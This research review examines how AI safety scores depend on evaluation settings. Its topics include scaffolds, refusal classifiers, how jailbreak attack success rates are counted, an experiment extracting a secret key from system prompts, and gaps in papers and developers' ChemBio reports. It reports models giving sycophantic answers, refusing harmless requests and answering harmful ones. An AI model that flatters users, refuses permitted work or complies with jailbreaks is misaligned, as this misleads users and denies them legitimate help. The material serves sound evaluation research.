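In an invented item in the style of BBQ, the passage says that a grandfather and his grandson were both in a phone shop, and the question asks who was struggling with the phone. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "not enough information". A worker might receive only "Which of the two is more likely to struggle with a phone?" Without the third option, it may well name the grandfather. The final call then chooses among the three options with that answer in its input.

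Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Option labels appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, since some items had no options, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. In the main experiment, on BBQ items with no determinable answer, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a stereotyped answer 2.7% of the time when called directly and 28.9% of the time under map-reduce.

He then tested the explanation by adding the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. The table shows the number of safe answers to 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

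| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for the next three models, and none for Llama 4 Maverick. Missing options therefore explain much of the drop on these two benchmarks, but they may not be the whole cause even for Claude Opus 4.6, because the prompt also gained a note to consider the options.

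A company that runs these models through this scaffold would still see the lower scores, but the drop is much weaker evidence that the models become more biased or less truthful when they delegate work. To judge whether they do, a reader needs to know what the scaffold showed the model at each step. The phrase "evaluated with a map-reduce agent" doesn't include that information.

### One scaffold, opposite effects

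On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score of the five models by only 0.4 pp. But Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a 35.6 pp difference between the two changes. Both models answered the same 500 items, and with that many, chance cannot plausibly explain either change. Reporting only the average would be accurate but would hide these changes from users of either model.

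Gringras looked for a cause in the smaller questions the models had written. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in its smaller questions on 50.4% of the items, and Llama 4 Maverick on 25.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a non-sycophantic answer on 18.7% of the items where it mentioned them, compared with 46.0% of the items where it didn't. This analysis was exploratory, and a model may be more likely to bring up the user's politics on items where it is already more inclined to agree.

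Part of Claude Opus 4.6's overall loss under map-reduce came from how unreadable replies were scored. The harness could not extract an answer from 5.7% of the model's replies on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. The loss is 14.7 pp if these replies count as unsafe and 10.7 pp if they are left out. For Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct, leaving out such replies turns a loss of 1.6 pp into a gain of 0.6 pp.

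The results for Claude Opus 4.6 need extra caution because Gringras built the test software mainly with that model, which could have shaped the prompts or extraction rules in its favor. He ran every model through the same code and repeated the main analysis without Claude Opus 4.6. When he excluded it, the effect of map-reduce shrank from −7.3 to −5.6 pp but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy items. Gringras, the study's only author, asks for an independent team to repeat it with software built using a different model.

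His disclosure of the settings is unusually thorough. He lists nine departures from the registered plan, including one where he accidentally limited the scaffolds to 1,024 output tokens instead of the planned 2,048, and the lower limit cut off some of Gemini's replies. But the four benchmarks cover a narrow part of safety, and he did not test whether scores for dangerous knowledge or deception change with the format.

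### Counting refusals by keyword

A refusal classifier decides whether a reply refuses a request. The simplest kind searches the reply for phrases typical of refusals. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used a keyword classifier on the refusal benchmark, which departed from his registered plan. The current version uses an LLM judge. He scored the same 11,622 replies both ways, so he could compare the two methods.

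They often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. Gringras checked five exploratory findings against both sets of marks, and the keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of them:

- It showed DeepSeek's score on borderline requests falling by 14.2 pp, while the judge showed a rise of 3.6 pp.
- It showed a measure of agreement collapsing by 28.6 pp, while the judge showed no change.
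- It flagged 39.3% of the scaffolds' intermediate replies as leaking harmful information, and the judge flagged 4.4%.
- It sorted the models into three distinct types of safety behaviour. With the judge, the distinction held only for clear-cut requests.

The finding that held up was that models refused harmless requests less often under map-reduce, by 15.3 percentage points with keyword scoring and 13.7 points with the judge's scoring.

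Gringras thinks keyword rules mistake long, rambling replies from scaffolds for partial compliance. That would make the error depend on the scaffold, which is much worse for a comparison than an error that affects every condition equally.

The LLM judge is also imperfect. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 94.7% of a sample. But when GPT-5.2 marked another 50 replies from the refusal benchmark, its kappa with the first judge was only 0.49. Gringras has no human marks to show which judge was right.

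The refusal score also combines two kinds of error: refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. Because 375 of the 500 requests are harmless, a model that answered everything would score 75%, slightly more than the 74.5% that the six models averaged with direct calls. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 improved by refusing fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), while Llama 4 Maverick got worse by refusing fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). The combined score alone would not let a reader distinguish these changes.

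Gringras found two more errors by reading raw prompts and replies in a side test of commercial agent software. In one, the rule for extracting answers accepted any single capital letter, so it read the pronoun "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" as an answer. After he fixed the rule, the gap between two products fell from 48 to 15 percentage points. In the other, the answer options were missing from the prompt, so no model chose "unknown" on BBQ and all of them appeared biased. Both results had plausible explanations other than bugs.

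### Attack success rates

Many safety papers test models with jailbreaks and report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare rates that do not measure the same thing.

Despite its name, the attack success rate usually counts requests instead of attempts. Some researchers allow only one reply per request, while others count a success if any of many replies is harmful. Allowing more replies raises the rate, just as repeated attempts raise a capability score. A request that succeeds in 1% of replies has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 independent replies. That number comes from a published comparison on one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, in which a team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31%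 for an older one. The new method could draw on 392 replies per request, with a scoring model choosing the best, while the older method had one. The new method may be better, but the comparison can't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

Readers need the results for each request to convert between a success rate based on one reply and a rate that counts any success in 49 replies. Suppose a fifth of the requests always succeed under one setting and the rest never do, while under another setting every request succeeds a fifth of the time. Both settings have a one-reply rate of 20%. The 49-reply rate is 20% for the first setting and nearly 100% for the second.

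The same effect is milder in real data. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the team's experiment with 49 sampling settings, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the sampling became more random. The team had concluded that some sampling settings made the models more vulnerable, but most of that effect came from how it counted successes.

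Unequal numbers of tries can also make an elaborate method look better than it is. Another study tested 17 methods, allowed each about 50 tries per request, and reported that the best one succeeded on 88% of requests against a Llama 2 model. Its baseline, which used one reply to each unmodified request, succeeded on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries each, the baseline rose to 83%. They used a different judge, so the remaining 5-point gap means little.

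Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that many tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 50 such replies. Beyer and colleagues want papers to separate one-try from many-try results and to check apparent successes by hand. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also call for fixing the rules for multiple attempts in advance.

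### Which requests, which settings, which judge

Two success rates can use the same counting rule and still measure different things because the requests differ. The study of 17 methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but many were mild. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political category, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. Answering a harmless question is not a safety failure, so a high rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

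Ordinary test settings also affect safety scores. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, changing one detail at a time and using only options a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack's success rate was 77% with Meta's own chat template, 85% with Hugging Face's default template and 71% with the model's weights stored at 8-bit precision. Without a system message, the rate fell to 47%. Beyer and colleagues say papers often leave out all of these details.

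Some of the smaller differences could be noise, since safety test sets are small. The common ones contain 100 to 500 requests, and researchers have used subsets of 40 or 50, often without reporting how they chose them. If 75 out of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The difference between two papers that report 45% and 55% on sets of that size may therefore be due to chance.

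The choice of judge also changes safety scores, by different amounts for different models. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges grade more than five million replies. The judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, even though the four models compared all descended from the same Mistral model. Scores also depend on how much of each reply the judge sees, and papers follow no common standard for this.

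A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still favour one of them. The earlier example of two equally safe chatbots with measured rates of 46% and 60% works this way. Half of the attacks on each chatbot really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

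For the first chatbot, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both chatbots, so readers couldn't detect this problem from its overall accuracy alone. Chouldechova and colleagues want papers to report the judge's error rates for each model, and Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for every new attack or defence.

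Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own recommendations. Testing attacks is expensive, and small test sets let university groups try ideas quickly. If an attack succeeds almost every time, 50 requests are enough to show that it works. Judges may never be exact because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and machine learning has progressed quickly in other areas despite flawed metrics. These are good reasons to accept rough numbers in early research and when an effect is very large, but not when someone has to decide whether a model with an attack success rate of 20% is safer than one with a rate of 26%.

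Some red-teaming does not need harm rates that can be compared across tests. A single harmful reply proves that the model can produce one, whatever the test settings were, and developers use such examples to find problems they had not thought of.

Some comparisons depend on how the success rate was calculated, and this information is often missing. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that papers frequently defined the success rate ambiguously and that the released code often left out the calculation. The logged data was also not detailed enough to recompute the rates, so they had to rerun the experiments. If researchers released the judge's mark for every attempt at every request, readers could calculate both the one-try and many-try rates.

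## Which settings do research papers leave out?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their audit after finding two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's public code, and still did not know which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold's version label had moved to different code in the meantime.

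Other groups have counted how often such details are missing in much larger sets of papers. They found that authors usually name the model and often print their prompts, but few give the exact model version, the date of the tests or the seeds and number of runs. The percentages vary widely, partly because the groups read different kinds of text and applied different standards for what counts as reported.

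### How the auditors counted

In an early audit, Balloccu and colleagues (2024) examined 255 studies that had tested ChatGPT. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the audit found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in a single year, which is a problem because a company can train later models on what users send it. Gringras and Salahshoor used the same approach, applying one fixed list of questions to every paper in a sample, to study evaluation settings instead.

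Auditors who read papers by hand can cover only a modest number. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, started from 2,090 papers published at three leading software engineering conferences since 2022. They removed short papers, searched the rest for words such as "LLM" and "prompt", and used three language models to pick out papers that applied generative models to automate software tasks. Six people then read the remaining papers, kept 286 and answered 11 questions about each. They practised on two overlapping batches and discussed their differences, but then only one person coded each paper, apart from a small spot check.

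Evertz, Risse and colleagues, in *Chasing Shadows*, collected 72 papers on language models and security from eight conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers separately rated each paper for nine common faults, then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 ratings out of 648 that remained in dispute. The two reviewers' average kappa, a measure of agreement, was a moderate 0.55, so another team might have rated quite a few papers differently.

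In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) studied pipelines, in which a model works with a search engine, other tools or a chain of prompts. Two people coded 55 papers from 2022 to 2025, marking each of eight items as present, partial or missing. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78. They marked doubtful cases as missing, which raises the count of omissions.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sample is the smallest, with twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, meaning models that take many steps and use tools, and the other four are older tests such as MMLU. One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass. The web versions of two agent papers failed to load, so their scores are based on the abstract and the repository's introductory page.

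Gringras and Salahshoor used DeepSeek V4 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, to review 18,574 papers that each tested at least one named model on an applied task, in fields including medicine, law, education, coding and scientific reasoning. The model read every title and abstract, and the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable PDF. It recorded whether the authors mentioned settings such as the reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor instructed it not to record similar dates, such as those of submission, publication or the model's release, as the date of the tests.

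The two researchers checked DeepSeek's answers against their own coding of 231 papers. They concentrated on questions that need judgement, such as whether an abstract draws its conclusion about one model or about AI in general. DeepSeek identified about three quarters of the abstracts they had coded as general, and it rarely mislabelled the others. When they ran the same prompt twice at a temperature of zero, the answers to this question matched 88.7% of the time.

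Their validation plan covered these judgements and the decision to include a paper. They added the full-text reading after registering their plan, so the full-text percentages deserve less confidence than the sample size suggests.

### What is missing most often

The table gives the main counts. The denominators differ even within one audit, because auditors counted only papers that the setting applied to and that they could read.

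| Setting | How many papers report it | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92.3% of 286 | Korn and colleagues |
| Exact model version | 16.4% of 286 | Korn and colleagues |
| Enough detail to identify the model | missing in 73.6% of 72, partly missing in another 12.5% | Evertz and colleagues |
| Date of the tests | 18.4% of 4,757 full texts | Gringras and Salahshoor |
| Reasoning on or off | 2.2% of 1,044 abstracts; 21.2% of 524 full texts | Gringras and Salahshoor |
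| All prompts, word for word | 57.7% of 286 | Korn and colleagues |
| At least one configuration parameter | 69.9% of 286 | Korn and colleagues |
| Seeds, sampling strategy, number of runs | missing in 75% of 55 | Pattnayak and Bhatia |
| Scaffold and its environment | in full in 0 of 8 agent papers, in part in 7 | Moghadasi and Ghaderi |

The two audits of model identity agree fairly well. Korn and colleagues accepted only a snapshot or date as an exact version, so "gpt-3.5" did not count. Evertz and colleagues also looked for the revision of an open model's files and its level of quantization. Both teams drew on the same three software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, so their samples may overlap.

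A looser definition of "model version" can make reporting look more complete. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an audit by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers from highly ranked journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version, probably because a name such as "GPT-4" was enough to count. In the same audit, 50.9% of papers gave the date of the queries and 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

Some papers name a product without giving the model version. Of the 8,775 papers from 2025 in Gringras and Salahshoor's sample, 810 had GPT-3.5 or older as their strongest model under the auditors' rules. Only 174 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others said just "ChatGPT", which the rules treat as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of them had probably tested a newer model, since ChatGPT was using newer models by then.

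Missing test dates were a bigger problem for the auditors, who wanted to measure how far each tested model lagged behind the best one available at the time. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150. When a paper gave no date, they assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication, which produced a median lag of 10.45 points. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median rose to 14.84 points when they assumed testing on the day of publication, and fell to 3.83 when they assumed testing a year before it. For the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with an index score, the median was 3.52.

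Those 746 papers may differ from the rest in other ways, so 3.52 may not apply to the whole literature. Still, the estimated lag changes almost fourfold depending on a date that most authors could have given in a few words. Authors gave it in 28% of the medical papers and 5% of the coding papers, and the rate has not clearly improved from year to year.

Papers report prompts more often than versions. Among software engineering papers, 57.7% print every prompt in full, and 69.6% print at least some. But only 46.5% mention refining the prompts during the research. For the rest, the researchers may have used their first attempt, or they may have tried many prompts without reporting it.

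Evertz and colleagues found "prompt sensitivity" in 31.9% of the 72 papers. They used this label for studies that relied on one fixed prompt for every model and experiment, or on a prompt too crude for the task. The figure is not a count of missing prompts, since a paper can print its prompt in full and still have this fault.

The 69.9% figure for configuration parameters overstates how fully papers reported them, because giving a single parameter was enough to count. Korn and colleagues recorded the temperature 131 times, the output token limit 33 times and top-p 29 times, so at most 46% of the papers gave a temperature and at most 12% gave an output limit. The output limit matters because a low one sharply reduced accuracy in Verma's tests.

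Agent papers' low marks for scaffolds partly reflect a strict standard. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave full marks only to papers that identified the software environment by a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents that changes whenever they do. None of the eight papers included one. AgentBench, for example, got only half marks, although it reports its prompts and the maximum number of turns.

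This audit gives each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields and averages them. The fields are the identity of the benchmark, the harness (including the scaffold), the inference settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers average 0.38 and the older benchmarks 0.66. But cost and failures are results of a run, not settings an evaluator chooses in advance. Without those two fields, the averages rise to 0.52 and 0.75, and the gap narrows slightly.

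Individual judgements matter a great deal in a sample of twelve. The auditor gave SWE-bench 0 for its harness because the original paper tested models without a scaffold, but acknowledges that "not applicable" would also have been reasonable. That score would raise the paper's total from 0.20 to 0.25. The article's table also gives AgentBench full marks for benchmark identity, while its text gives all eight agent papers, including AgentBench, 0.5.

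Gringras and Salahshoor checked the full text of 3,052 papers against a list of settings and found that 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to the model. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, and it was zero among 705 education papers.

A paper that is complete by that standard could still omit settings that strongly affect scores. The two researchers point out that the list does not include the choice of LLM judge. None of the five audits counts the answer-extraction rule separately, although changing that rule can move a score by more than changing most of the settings they do count.

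### Can anyone rebuild a test from the paper?

Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the 55 papers in their sample, without running any models. They used only the article and its appendix, ignored released code, and counted a success only if the paper fully specified the model, prompts, decoding parameters (such as temperature), retrieval data and evaluation protocol. They report success in 2 of the 20 cases.

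Their own breakdown does not support those two successes. In it, no paper fully specified the model, the generation prompt or the decoding parameters. Fourteen gave the decoding parameters in part and six not at all. Under the stated rule, the number of successes should be zero.

They may have let partial information pass when they thought it was enough for a rerun, which would make the rule they applied looser than the one they describe. The breakdown lists missing decoding parameters as an obstacle in 60% of the cases, even though all 20 papers fell short of full disclosure. The result still shows that readers could rebuild very few of these evaluations from the text alone, but the 10% is not a reliable estimate.

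The figures for prompts also conflict. In the main audit, 64% to 72% of papers gave their generation prompts, depending on the type of pipeline, so at most 36% lacked them. Yet Pattnayak and Bhatia name missing prompts as the main obstacle to reproduction in 40% of papers. If none of the 20 papers in the reconstruction test gave its prompts in full, at most 64% of all 55 papers could have done so. The main audit may have counted prompts in repositories, which would explain the second discrepancy but not the first.

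The figures on randomness are more consistent. Only 12% to 17% of papers, depending on pipeline type, fully reported the seeds, sampling strategy and number of runs, while 75% left them out and a few gave some of them. Records of intermediate steps, such as a system's searches and tool calls, were missing from 61% of papers. Without them, an outsider who gets a different score cannot find the step where the two runs diverged.

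### What the counts cannot show

Some of the missing settings are probably in released code. Korn and colleagues asked what each paper provides, so a prompt that was only in a replication package would count as missing. Gringras and Salahshoor read PDFs and abstracts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also checked repositories, and for two of their twelve papers the repository had more of the relevant detail than the paper. For a third, Mind2Web, the paper had more. None of the audits counted how many of the missing settings appear in code, so the number that appear nowhere is unknown.

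Just 2.2% of abstracts state the reasoning mode, but this is a poor measure of what authors disclosed, since they normally put such details in the methods section. The figure matters for readers who see only the abstract, such as a doctor searching for studies. The 21.2% from full texts is the better measure of underreporting.

A paper may also omit a setting because the researchers did nothing unusual. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools report whether the model had access to any. If a researcher sent one prompt through an API and never mentioned tools, most readers would correctly guess that the model had none. That guess is less reliable for a chat website, which may search the web without being asked. An audit that counts both cases as omissions overstates the problem in the first.

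The full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could read are not a random sample. Half of them are medical, compared with 28% of the papers without a readable PDF, and medical papers include test dates far more often than coding papers do. The 18.4% reporting rate for dates may therefore be too high for the literature as a whole. Papers from 2026, when reporting was more complete, are underrepresented, which biases the rates for some settings downward. Korn and colleagues' sample is older. They estimate that many of its papers were written by mid-2024.

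No audit shows that a missing detail changed a published result, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they do not know whether it would have. Evertz and colleagues come closest to testing this. They re-implemented a published method for detecting hate speech on Twitter and ran it with three OpenAI models. The original paper had identified its model only as GPT-4.

| Model | Accuracy | Hateful posts caught | Flagged posts that were hateful |
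|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 61.5% | 88.1% |

The two newer models applied a narrower definition of hate. For example, GPT-4.1 classified an insult aimed at an unvaccinated person as toxic but not hateful, because it did not incite violence or hatred. The oldest model labeled it hate, which matched the human label.

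These snapshots are of different models, however. GPT-4.1 is a separate product, and elsewhere in the same paper Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who sees only "GPT-4" could not rule out the Turbo version, so the 41-percentage-point gap between the first two rows fairly illustrates the risk, but the third row does not. The experiment also does not show which model the original team used.

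A second experiment compared snapshots of the same model. The researchers put a secret key in the model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next one in 16.1%. For GPT-4o, the rates for three snapshots were all between 0.1% and 1.0%, so not reporting the snapshot would hardly have mattered.

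For open models, how the files were packaged made a larger difference. At 4-bit precision, CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 15.5% of attempts in the version from Ollama and 58.2% in the version from TheBloke, two sources of ready-to-run models. A paper that reported "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" would satisfy most auditors but leave this gap of 43 percentage points unexplained. Evertz and colleagues present all of this as an illustration of how much variation an omission can hide. Their results don't show how much was hidden in the 62 papers they marked as ambiguous.

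### Why researchers leave settings out

None of these auditors asked authors why they had left details out, but Korn and colleagues surveyed people who review papers for the three conferences and analysed 89 responses. Of these reviewers, 82% considered the exact model version essential, and 69% said the same of the exact prompts. Only 17% of the people contacted replied, and those who care about prompts may have been more likely to do so. That can't fully explain the gap between the 82% of reviewers who want exact versions and the 16% of papers that give them.

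Korn and colleagues suggest several reasons why papers leave out evaluation settings. Conferences limit page counts, so authors cut details that seem minor. Many researchers consider prompt wording a technical detail rather than part of the method. Some may not know that a provider can update a model without changing its name, or may assume that the updates make no difference. Reviewers also disagree about which details are essential, so papers can pass review without them. One reviewer called the absence of exact prompts "understandable given page limits, but still disappointing".

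Page limits cannot be the main reason papers leave out the exact model version. An identifier such as "gpt-4-0613" is ten characters long, while a prompt can fill half a page, yet authors print their prompts more than three times as often as they give an exact version. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that two sentences would cover the version, the reasoning mode and the level of capability the authors claim to test. Page limits better explain missing prompts and worked examples.

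Habit fits the evidence better. Medicine has had reporting guidelines for AI studies for several years, and medical researchers report their test dates five to six times as often as coding researchers do. This is only a correlation, and medical researchers may be more used to recording dates for other reasons. Reporting has also lagged behind changes in the models. Developers introduced a choice of reasoning mode in late 2024, so researchers had no reason to mention one before then.

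Lack of awareness is harder to establish. Evertz and colleagues marked 62 papers as ambiguous about the model and found that none acknowledged the problem, which they take as a sign that few researchers know about it. But an author who noticed the problem could usually fix it by adding the identifier, and the paper would then drop out of the count. The remaining papers would therefore be unlikely to mention the problem even if most researchers knew about it. The small number of authors who added the identifier is better evidence that awareness is low.

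Researchers may also not know the settings themselves. Someone who tests a model through a chat website usually can't see which snapshot replied, and Sarkar found that using a programming interface doesn't always reveal it either. Default values are easy to overlook, and so are mistakes such as the halved token limit in Gringras's scaffold experiments.

Some omissions may be convenient for researchers. Running an agent benchmark in full can cost thousands of dollars per model, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe papers that test a subset of the tasks without saying so. They also speculate that researchers leave out costs because the figures would make their results look expensive. They found no false statements in the twelve papers and gave zeros only for omissions. They conclude that having the harness record its settings during each run would help more than stricter peer review, because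 reviewers can't recover settings that weren't recorded.

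## Which settings do developers' reports and public leaderboards leave out?

Model reports usually name the tests a developer ran and give the scores, but they describe the settings unevenly. In spring 2025, three of the most detailed reports did not fully describe elicitation for their tests on chemical and biological weapons. Public leaderboards often give less detail. In a large collection of public scores from June 2026, 96.5% of the entries lack at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the token limit.

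A setting missing from a developer's model report can be harder to recover than one missing from a research paper. Developers run some safety tests on private questions, or on versions of the model with the safeguards removed, so outsiders have no other source for the setting.

### Three model reports against one checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks but not trials with human participants, and it is for judging how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is.

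Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to assess. Some others had released no report for their main model or had written too little about these tests, so the results describe the companies that report more. All three researchers had helped write the checklist. It was published after the reports, so the developers could not have followed it.

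Two of the researchers separately checked most of the tests against every applicable criterion, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied and writing down why. All three then met to settle disagreements, and took a majority vote when they could not agree. Only one person initially assessed the Gemini report, for lack of time. The team sent its judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finishing. When a developer had withheld a detail for security reasons, the team gave credit if an outside party had vouched for it.

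The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic ones. Counting alternatives once leaves 23, the total Reed and colleagues use. The table shows their counts for particular tests.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
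| Claude 4 | Questions from LAB-Bench, on biology research (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

These counts include partial credit. Across all the tests in the three reports, the developers fully met only eight of the 23 criteria even once, and partly met another eight. They could have learned a good deal from one another's examples of meeting those 16, even partly. OpenAI could also have used its fuller description of ProtocolQA as a model for describing the long-form questions in the same document.

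Several criteria cover things other than settings, such as an explanation of the threat, predictions about future models, or any disagreement over what the results meant, so a low count does not show how many settings a report leaves out. Reed and colleagues also accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

No report met the remaining seven criteria, and Reed and colleagues single out three of them. No developer printed an example question, gave full details of elicitation, or said what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

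Missing details about elicitation matter most for interpreting scores, because they include many of the settings that can change a score by tens of percentage points. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is reassuring, but weak elicitation can produce one. Readers who don't know how hard the developer tried to elicit those abilities can't tell a harmless model from a poorly tested one. An example question would also help by showing how difficult the test is and what kind of answer it expects.

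Reed and colleagues thought model reports were becoming more detailed and recommended repeating the comparison on newer ones. No one seems to have repeated it on reports from 2026, so these results may not describe current practice.

### One virology test in three reports

All three reports included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created the test. Reed and colleagues found that the three developers described it quite differently.

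| Detail | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Choose one option | Choose every correct option | Choose one option |
| Scores of human experts | Given | Given | Missing |
| Labelled confidence intervals | Missing | Missing | Given |
| Example question | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Full details of elicitation | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Choosing one option is much easier than finding every correct one. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the choice could affect the results. o3 scored the same as its predecessor o1 in the easier format but clearly better in the harder one, so the choice did matter. The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, because SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder format only after the o3 report came out. The o3 report also clearly explained OpenAI's own change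 to ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it matched experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. They note that their virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts answered a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

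Readers learn even less about private tests. The Claude 4 report includes 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Anthropic has not released. They are described in the report as covering biological weapons and steps in turning an agent into one. Readers cannot tell whether the answers should be facts or plans, or whether they should be summaries or exact technical detail. A score on the test could mean that a model knows what is in an encyclopedia or that it could guide an experiment.

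Whether safeguards were active is one of the most important settings to report. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a newer document from outside the developer, states that OpenAI switched off its filters for hazardous biology questions during the tests and that the scores come from a "representative launch candidate". Readers therefore know that the filters could not have caused a low score, and that the released model may differ slightly from the tested one. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier concerns about developers who reported dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

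### Developers that report much less

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers had published about safety tests on models available in late 2025. The table summarizes its comparison. "Methods" means the developer described at least some of its method, a much weaker standard than STREAM's.

| Developer and model | Chemical and biological | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Deception and related behaviour |
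|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Methods | Methods | Methods | Methods |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Methods | Methods | Methods | Methods |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Methods | Methods | Methods | Methods in a separate paper |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Methods | Methods | Nothing | Methods |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Tests mentioned, no methods | Brief methods | Nothing | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
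| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No tests named | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the tools and agent scaffold, and the use of model variants trained to be helpful without refusing. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentioned that OpenAI had set the model to its most verbose level. These descriptions don't establish that the developers had published full details of elicitation, because the institute recorded which topics a report covered but not how thoroughly.

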